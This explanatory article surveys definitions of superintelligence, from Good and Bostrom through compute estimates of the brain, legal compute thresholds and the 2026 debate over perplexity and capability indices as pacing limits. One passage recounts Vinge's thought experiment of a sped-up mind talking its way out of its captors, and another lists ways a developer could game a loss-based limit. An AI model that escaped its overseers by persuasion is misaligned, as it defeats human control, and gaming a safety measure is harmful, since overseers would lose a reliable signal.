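# Definitions of superintelligence: computing power, general capability and narrow systems

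## What the word superintelligence has been used to mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability. The best-known definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across "virtually all domains of interest". Nearly everyone who uses the word today is thinking of artificial intelligence (AI), although the definition doesn't require a machine. People also use the word more loosely for very fast hardware, a program with very high test scores, or a program that beats everybody at a single task.

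Four machines show how much these uses differ. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more accurately than any person. A chess program beats the world champion. A large data centre does more arithmetic in a second than all of humanity could do by hand in a year. A current AI model, of the kind behind chatbots, processes several books in seconds and does expert work in several fields. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly from Google DeepMind, lists some of the year's AI results: a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system.

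The data centre, the calculator, the chess program and the AI model each surpass people at something. The data centre would count as superintelligent if the word meant computing power, and the calculator and chess program would both count if it meant mastery of one task. Bostrom's definition excludes all three, and only the AI model needs closer examination. Genewein and colleagues judge that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match a human in all areas.

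### Basic terms

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers, or in FLOP per second for a rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people also use the word for the chips that do the calculation.

In pretraining, developers run a very large amount of text, images or sound through a model and adjust its internal settings until it predicts such material well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later, in reinforcement learning, they reward the model for outputs they want and penalise it for those they do not. The reward may depend on which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report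 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra compute when the model is used. A model therefore has no single level of ability, so the same model may solve a problem when it runs for an hour and fail when it runs for a second.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare systems with one another or with people. Superhuman performance means doing better than people on a stated task, but not necessarily on any other. A narrow system is competent at only one task or a small family of tasks, however well it performs them; the calculator and the chess program are both narrow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at roughly the level of a typical human across most cognitive tasks. A system that is superhuman on some tasks and below human level on others has what researchers call a jagged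 profile. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's intellect

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do (Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The statistician I. J. Good gave the first influential definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used the definition to argue that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

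Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at "all" intellectual activities, which is more than his argument for an intelligence explosion needs. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the explosion, whatever its ability in poetry or diplomacy. The requirement therefore describes the finished machine as Good pictured it, and a reader can accept the argument without believing that the process must start with such a machine.

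*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) also defines superintelligence broadly. A superintelligence has to be "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and Bostrom counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among the fields. It could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and the definition leaves open whether it would be conscious. An FAQ entry that Bostrom posted in August 1998 adds a human brain with extra circuitry to the list.

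Bostrom's definition excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Here a lack of breadth counts against an entity whose scientific output no single person could match.

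Most writers now cite the 2014 definition quoted at the outset, though Bostrom offered it only tentatively. His book also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence, as Erler and Müller (2025) point out in *AI as IA*. They explain the phrase as a system that vastly surpasses people in one cognitive domain and has no use outside it, and they give the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. The narrow use of the word therefore has a source in the same book as the general one, and readers can tell the two apart only when writers keep the adjective "domain-specific".

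Bostrom also distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines the second form as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. Pablo and Leo's entry *Quality superintelligence* defines the third as a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5* (Grace, 2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's book, compares the three forms to ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

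Not all the forms clearly fit the general definition. On Grace's reading, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, but it is not necessarily better or faster at the work they can do. Such a system might discover physics beyond any human mind and still be a mediocre translator or negotiator. It would then be a quality superintelligence but would not meet the general definition's requirement of "virtually all domains".

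Defining superintelligence by speed has drawn the sharpest criticism. Wilks observes that very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent, so speed alone cannot be sufficient for intelligence. This objection does not apply to Bostrom's speed form of superintelligence, which is a system that can do what a human mind does, but faster.

Wilks also doubts Bostrom's claim that any one of the three forms could eventually develop the technology for the others. He argues that although processors have become far faster, AI improved because of better theories, better algorithms and greater capacity. But his evidence is about hardware running programs that people wrote, while Bostrom's claim is about a fast mind that could do the research itself. A team of engineers with a thousand years of thinking time might well find better algorithms, depending on how much of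 the research they could do without waiting for experiments.

### Quantity, range and comparison class

In September 1998 a participant in the mailing-list discussion *Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI* quoted Bostrom's definition and imagined giving it to a philosopher in Roman times and asking for a test. The philosopher would make little progress, because a test needs a quantity to measure, a range of tasks to measure it on, and a comparison class of people the system has to surpass. "Much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" refers to all three without specifying any of them precisely. The main definitions also differ from one another, as do Bostrom's own.

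| Definition | Quantity | Range of tasks | Comparison class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ability in intellectual activities | All of them | Any person, however clever |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Being "smarter" | Practically every field | The best human brains |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Cognitive performance | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans, with no further detail |
| Bostrom's preliminary wording, as Wilks quotes it | Performance | Many very general cognitive domains | The best current human minds |
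| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Performance on tasks | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Large groups of human experts |

Of the three, the quantity gets the least attention, because words like "smarter" and "performance" seem to specify one already. It could be operations per second, accuracy at predicting text, or a single score combining results on many benchmarks. It could also be how well a system achieves goals across many different environments, which is the idea behind the formal measure that Genewein and colleagues borrow from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. These quantities rank the four machines differently. The data centre ranks far ahead on operations per second, given that Bostrom's 1998 estimates for the human brain ran from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. But its lead would be the same if every chip were multiplying random numbers, which is a good reason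 to treat compute as something that can produce intelligence and to look elsewhere for a measure of it.

Wilks explains that Bostrom needs the phrase about many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Without it, even the first adding machine would count as superintelligent. With it, the definition depends on how domains are counted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt such models to a variety of tasks, whereas Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaFold as superhuman in a single domain and therefore not a superintelligence. Both descriptions are fair, because a biochemist may divide molecular structure prediction into many domains where a philosopher sees one. "Virtually all" is also vague, since it permits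 some exceptions without indicating how many or how serious they may be.

The comparison class matters most for the AI model. A model that drafts a better legal letter than a typical adult may draft a worse one than a good lawyer, who may in turn do worse than a large firm. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median human and superintelligence above large, well-coordinated groups of experts. They concede that a system that only matches experts, but does so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 wording mentions only "humans", so someone could use it to defend any of these thresholds.

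A comparison class also needs a time limit. The same 1998 discussion, *Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, includes the argument that if a superintelligence is computable, people could in principle simulate it step by step and so do everything it does, given enough time and resources. This is correct but offers no practical reassurance, because the simulation might take longer than the age of the universe. Saying that people cannot do something therefore always means that they cannot do it within some period and with some set of tools.

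The choice of definition matters because the word appears in official documents, company names, proposed bans and forecasts. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) lists a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", dated September 29, 2026, among its references. The word is also in the names of Safe Superintelligence, which the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta created in 2025. Public figures have called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and developers would need to know what such a ban covers. Inspectors can check a limit on compute, but it might also cover a weather simulation. If the limit is performance in virtually all domains, somebody has to choose the domains and run the tests. The definition also affects whether a forecast counts as correct. Good thought it more probable than not that people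 would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from his paper. He was wrong by his own definition but right in the domain-specific sense, because Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The research group AI Impacts avoided this problem in its 2022 survey of AI researchers by asking when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

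## Superintelligence as computing power

The case for treating computing power as intelligence starts from the idea that thinking is a form of computation. If so, a brain does a finite amount of computation each second, and a computer that does as much could in principle think as well as a brain. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, but a data centre doesn't have these limits. A machine with a million times a brain's compute could therefore run a million human-level minds at once, one such mind a million times faster, or a mind with a larger design than a skull could hold.

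The history of AI lends this some support. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec reviewed thirty years of computer vision and found that ability had risen with processing speed. At one million instructions per second (1 MIPS), a program could follow a white line. At 10 MIPS it could follow patches of grey well enough to guide a cruise missile, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Bostrom made a similar point about the 1970s, when computers had roughly an insect's processing power and, in his judgement, roughly its intelligence. Compute is the quantity to track if researchers reliably find the software soon after they can afford the hardware.

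All of this concerns what a machine with enough compute could do. Calling that machine superintelligent is a separate claim, which few of the people who estimated the brain's compute made deliberately.

### How much compute matches a brain

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That makes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he arrived at 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the whole brain.

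Moravec also checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, which played chess about as well as Kasparov. Its special chips did the work of a computer running at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. The numbers agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec called plausible. The check is weak because Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction.

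Bostrom got his upper estimate by multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounding the result to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. His lower estimate was Moravec's figure. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second for reproducing what each brain region does and 10<sup>19</sup> for simulating every neuron and connection in detail.

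The most recent and most careful of these studies is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, including one that sets an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation. He found estimates from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second plausible. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed at under 10%.

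The earlier authors counted "instructions" or "calculations", while Carlsmith counts FLOP. Treating these units as equivalent is imprecise, but the error is probably small compared with the differences between the estimates.

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Colossus 2*, a database entry updated in November 2026, that the data centre of that name has 1,475,000 "H100-equivalents" of computing power. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the low precision AI uses, which is roughly Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain. The whole site comes to about 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second.

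| Estimate | Basis | FLOP per second for one brain | Colossus 2, in brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Scaled up from the retina | 10<sup>14</sup> | 15 million |
| Carlsmith, 2020, probably enough | Several methods compared | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.5 million |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Count of neurons and connections | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 74,000 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper estimate | Count of neurons and connections | 10<sup>17</sup> | 15,000 |
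| Kurzweil, 2005, detailed simulation | Every neuron and connection | 10<sup>19</sup> | 150 |
| Carlsmith, 2020, unlikely to need more | Several methods compared | 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.5 |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten million, and Colossus 2 exceeds all of them. The comparison ignores memory and how fast data moves between chips, which Carlsmith warns matter just as much in practice. Still, Colossus 2 seems to qualify as a superintelligence if the term is defined by compute alone.

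### What a pure compute definition gets wrong

Under a definition based only on computing power, Colossus 2 would be superintelligent even if all its chips did nothing but multiply random numbers. In that case, it couldn't answer a question or play noughts and crosses.

A defender might reply that compute measures what a machine could do with the best possible program, whatever program it is running now. The machine's intelligence would then depend on a program that perhaps nobody has written or knows how to write. In a 2005 postscript to his paper, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, above Moravec's figure for the brain, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have followed. Anyone who accepted both Moravec's figure and the compute definition would have had to say that Blue Gene/L was already more intelligent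 than a human.

The definition also underrates efficient systems. Carlsmith points out that the most efficient way to do a task may differ from the brain's, so 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is not a minimum. If a programmer found a way to do everything a person can do with 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second, the resulting system would count as a thousandth of a person under the compute definition.

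Equating intelligence with computing power would also produce strange rankings. Epoch AI tracks which AI data centre has the most computing capacity. Amazon's site at New Carlisle took the lead in June 2025. The lead then passed to a Microsoft site in Atlanta, back to New Carlisle, to Meta's Prometheus, back to New Carlisle, and to Prometheus again in May 2026. If compute were intelligence, the world's most intelligent system would have changed five times in a year, each time because a company had switched on more chips.

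Estimates of the brain's computing power start from what a brain can do and work out how much compute would be enough to reproduce it, so even they don't treat compute as intelligence. Moravec's figure of 10<sup>14</sup> depends on first deciding that seeing, talking and planning are the abilities to match. If he had counted only the sums a person can do, his figure would have been far lower, since he puts human ability at general calculation below one instruction per second.

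Kurzweil accepts this when he calls brain-level hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level ability. He is less careful in his 2005 appendix, where he projects calculations per second and concludes that machine intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a factor of billions before 2050. Because the projection covers only hardware, the conclusion follows only if the software is also developed and makes intelligence grow in proportion to the number of calculations.

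### A fast dog and a fast human

Compute could still matter by making a mind faster, so the better test is to change only the speed of a mind that already works. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would pass in under nine hours.

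Most people will answer no, because speed only multiplies how much a mind gets done. A dog makes no progress on algebra, so a million times as much dog thinking would still yield no algebra. Vinge adds that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, but the new ability would then come from the rewiring, not the speed.

The thought experiment rests on intuition, since nobody has observed a dog's mind running for a thousand years. Evolution turned animals no cleverer than dogs into people, as a sceptic could point out, but it did so by changing brains over many generations, which the thought experiment rules out.

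A human mind would gain more from the same speed than a dog's would, because people can already make some progress on almost any intellectual problem, and they can write down what they learn and build on it. The sped-up mind would live through more than 2,700 years for every day that passed outside. Vinge imagines such a mind locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and he has little doubt that it would find a way to talk its way out. It could also learn every written language, work through all of mathematics and rehearse each sentence of a negotiation for what felt like weeks.

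Even so, a fast human would gain little on tasks that require waiting for events in the outside world. At a million times human speed, a three-year drug trial would take three million years of the fast mind's time. Fixed capacity would also be a limit. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), another version of the same essay, Vinge argues that a mind whose capacity never grows would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. The fast mind would experience that many years in a day or two of real time.

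Vinge called the fast human "weak superhumanity" and kept "strong superhumanity" for a mind that was more than a sped-up human. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom called the same two ideas weak and strong superintelligence. Whether the weak kind meets the general definition depends on how time is measured. A fast human would outperform everyone in most fields over one day of outside time, but given equal thinking time, it would do no better than the person it was copied from. Bostrom writes that human-level AIs "would still get smarter" if their processors sped up and nothing else changed, but he doesn't address whether getting more done in the same time counts as getting smarter.

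So speed can be enough for a kind of superintelligence, but, as the example of the dog shows, only if the mind being sped up is already general.

### Effective compute

Developers can also get more from a machine without adding chips. If a new algorithm does the same work with half the operations, the effect is the same as doubling the hardware, and effective compute counts both kinds of gain together. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly rates. Hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make a given amount of compute go about 3 times as far:

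1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10, which would compound to a factor of 10 billion over a decade. The first two rates describe physical computing power and multiply to 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. The third rate, for algorithmic gains, adds no operations. It is also among the less certain, since another study that Genewein and colleagues cite puts it at about 6 times a year, which would make the total 22.5.

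Effective compute is a better guide to ability than raw compute because it accounts for improvements in software. But it can't define intelligence either, since researchers need a measure of ability before they can calculate effective compute. One well-known estimate is based on how much compute later programs needed to match the score that AlexNet, an image-recognition program, achieved in 2012. Researchers had to choose both the task and the score, and a different task would give a different rate of improvement, and so a different amount of effective compute for the same machine.

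Genewein and colleagues also leave open how much new ability each increase in effective compute will produce. If returns diminish sharply, exponential growth in compute may produce only linear growth in ability. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it too will grow exponentially. The best-studied regularities relate compute to pretraining loss, meaning how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and even some of those break down at larger scales. Compute contributes to intelligence but is not the same thing, so a system's ability has to be measured separately.

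Compute is an unusually powerful cause, and the same paper explains why by listing six advantages that digital systems have over brains. A digital system can take in and put out information faster, and it can think faster, either by speeding up each step or by doing many steps in parallel. Its working memory can be far larger. It can move to a better computer. Its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can start and stop the copies as they like. The copies can also share what they learn directly, without putting it into words. Genewein and colleagues argue that each of these advantages grows with more compute, while people benefit from faster computers only indirectly.

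The same advantages would apply to a calculator program. Its owners could make a million copies and run each on a faster chip, but the copies could still only do arithmetic. The advantages multiply whatever abilities the software already has, much as speed did for the dog and the human. They may even have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep, abstract models of the world partly because they can take in and communicate so little at a time, and that a machine without this limit might never need to form them. Training on human writing seems to pass on many human abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether it passes on enough.

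### Is the machine more intelligent or only better equipped?

Some critics accept everything on that list but argue that "superintelligence" is the wrong word, because a machine with more speed and memory would be better equipped than a person but not more intelligent. One version of the argument has four premises.

1. Intelligence is the ability to resolve conflicts under constraint, such as missing information, scarce resources or incompatible demands.
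2. There are exactly eight basic ways, or "modes", of doing this, and human minds already have all of them.
3. Speed, memory, copying and self-improvement make the modes work faster and more widely but never add a ninth.
4. A mind counts as superintelligent only if it is different in kind, which would take a new mode.

It follows that no machine will be superintelligent, however much hardware it has. Similarly, a crane lifts more than a person and a car travels faster, but both do the same kind of thing a person does.

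The fourth premise uses a different criterion from Bostrom's, which is whether a system greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. His definition doesn't mention modes, so a machine that used the same eight modes as a person and outdid every person at physics, law and diplomacy would satisfy it. The critics may prefer another word for such a machine, but they haven't shown that it can't be built.

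The third premise is true only in a sense that makes it unimportant. As a simple proof in computer science shows, more memory can make new problems solvable as well as speed up old ones. A program with a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match, even if it runs forever, because it eventually loses count of how many are open. If its memory can grow with the formula, the task is easy. People are in a better position than the fixed-memory program because they can use paper, but they can still run out of time.

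The argument depends most on its second premise, which has the least support. Its defenders describe four kinds of response (reallocation, reinterpretation, restructuring and reorganisation) to three kinds of constraint. They need a reason to discard four of the twelve combinations, and another to believe that the categories cover everything. They also say that they cannot conceive of a ninth mode, but one may exist that humans are unable to conceive of.

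Vinge's example of the dog raises a more general difficulty for the critics. If dogs have all eight modes, then a dog differs from a physicist only in equipment, and a difference in equipment can be as large as anyone worried about superintelligence has supposed. If dogs lack some of the modes, then evolution has added modes before, and the critics need to explain why no more could be added beyond those humans have.

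They also argue that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so an answer that nobody could ever explain to people wouldn't be an intelligent answer. This argument again depends heavily on what "enough time" means. A person might check every line of a million-line proof and never see why the theorem is true, and an explanation that takes longer than a lifetime is no use to anyone who has to act on it.

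The critics' argument about risk is stronger. A system with ordinary human failings could do enormous damage if it worked at electronic speed and controlled a power grid, whether or not anyone called it superintelligent. This is a good reason to study fast, flawed systems, but it doesn't show that more capable ones are impossible.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers use compute for a more modest purpose, to decide which AI models need extra regulation. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the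 total. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026.

These figures are total operations, while the brain estimates are operations per second. At its full theoretical speed, Colossus 2 would do 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about two hours and 10<sup>26</sup> in about nineteen, though real training runs are much slower. A brain that does 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would take about thirty years to do 10<sup>24</sup>, a tenth of the EU threshold.

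Neither law treats compute as a definition of intelligence. Both apply only to models built for a wide range of tasks, which excludes a weather simulation however much compute it uses. A developer can also contest the EU's presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and can check it afterwards against records of which chips were used and for how many hours.

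As algorithms improve, training compute becomes a steadily less reliable measure of ability. Suppose a certain level of ability takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training today. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively assume, the same ability will take less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a little over two years, and developers could then reach it without crossing either threshold. At six times a year, this would take about fifteen months. The largest training runs also keep growing, so a fixed threshold applies to a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. Neither threshold includes the compute a model uses when it answers questions, which also raises its ability.

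The Commission can amend the EU threshold as technology changes, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

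## Prediction error and capability indices as measures of intelligence

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of its most capable, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in December, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). So California's compute threshold would miss some of the best models in the world. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic agree that it would be better to measure trained models directly, but they disagree about what to measure.

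On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from one simple process, "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)" on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly make use of the result. He therefore proposes tracking how well models predict text after pretraining. Labs would agree on common limits based partly on this measure, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

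### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To score the model, researchers run it through text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The average is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction. For a text of N tokens:

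loss = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

Suppose the text continues with "green tea", and the model gave "green" a probability of 1/2 and then "tea" a probability of 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693 and 2.079, and the loss is their average, 1.386. The perplexity is e<sup>1.386</sup>, or 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

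Prediction is equivalent to compression because a good code uses fewer bits for likely tokens and more for unlikely ones. If the sender and receiver of a message have the same model, the sender needs one bit for a token with probability 1/2 and three bits for a token with probability 1/8. If "green tea" consists of one token of each kind, it takes four bits, or two per token, which equals a loss of 1.386 nats per token (2 × ln 2). Conversely, any efficient code that uses three bits for a token in effect assigns it a probability of 1/8, so a better compressor contains a better predictor.

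According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a reader who knows nothing about the language needs about 16 bits to pick one token from a modern model's whole vocabulary, and a reader who knows only how common each token is needs about 11. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, needed about 1.4 bits per token on OpenAI's test. Much of this reduction comes from grammar and common phrasing, but some of it requires reasoning. For example, a file of software tests may list the number that a function should return for a given input, and a model that has never seen the file can predict that number reliably only by working out what the function does. This is the best reason to expect prediction to improve along with intelligence.

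### OpenAI's measurements

A model that had memorised the test would predict it perfectly, so the test must use text that was not in the training data. OpenAI uses its own private code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on OpenAI's work, includes a remark that the codebase is "a very good held out" because the company knows it is not public. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019 and has used this kind of test since GPT-3.5.

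The figures below come from two reports on Pachocki's post: overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026).

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: effective reasoning in written steps |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
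| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further new abilities, which Pachocki expects but cannot specify |

A small fall in average loss, such as from 2.69 to 2.14, can accompany a large gain in ability, such as that from an early chatbot to a machine that solves open problems. Most tokens in code are easy to predict, and the average gives a closing bracket the same weight as the key step of an algorithm. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on hard reasoning, and a new model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss falls by only 0.022, even though it has gone from nearly always failing at the hard part to nearly always succeeding.

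For the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published loss figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change of slope is partly an artefact of the measurement. One possible cause is that recent models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected comparison would make the later model look worse than it is. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports both concerns but expresses doubt that the acceleration is an artefact. It also notes OpenAI's admission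 that its set of held-out data is small.

Equal steps on this scale may not be equal steps in ability either. Nobody could predict every name a programmer picks for a variable, so the lowest possible loss is above zero, and Pachocki concedes that its value is unknown. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the remaining avoidable error if the minimum were 0.6, but about a tenth if it were 0.2.

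The right-hand column of the table also records observations that no theory predicted. In a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had foreseen which abilities would appear at which loss. Someone who knew in 2023 that a future model would reach a loss of 0.76 could not have worked out that it would solve open problems in mathematics.

### Anthropic's reply

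Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Losses published by different companies are not comparable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but each company tested its models on its own code. The gap may reflect how repetitive the code is or how each company splits it into tokens, so it is not evidence that one model is three times as good as the other.

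Kaplan's first drawback is that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic has a capability index, a single score that it estimates from results on many benchmarks, and Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside it. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Model | Log-perplexity (each company's own code) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
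| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI made little progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its models improved greatly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that the techniques behind reasoning models gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

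Pachocki counts it as a shortcoming of perplexity that reasoning in written steps doesn't lower it. He thinks later techniques harness intelligence already in the pretrained model, which suggests the defence that loss measures potential and reinforcement learning only brings it out. This resembles the defence of the compute definition but is more plausible, because a pretrained model already contains much knowledge and methods for drawing it out exist. But a definition of superintelligence has to be about what a system can do, and GPT-4o and o1 had very different abilities despite having the same measured potential.

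The second drawback is that a developer could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. 机器之心 lists several ways, including changing how the last part of pretraining adjusts the model, training it partly on some other objective, or testing it on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, whereas to get a poor benchmark score on purpose it would have to make its product worse or lie. In an extreme case, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives probability zero to any token containing one. A single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, even if it were brilliant at everything else.

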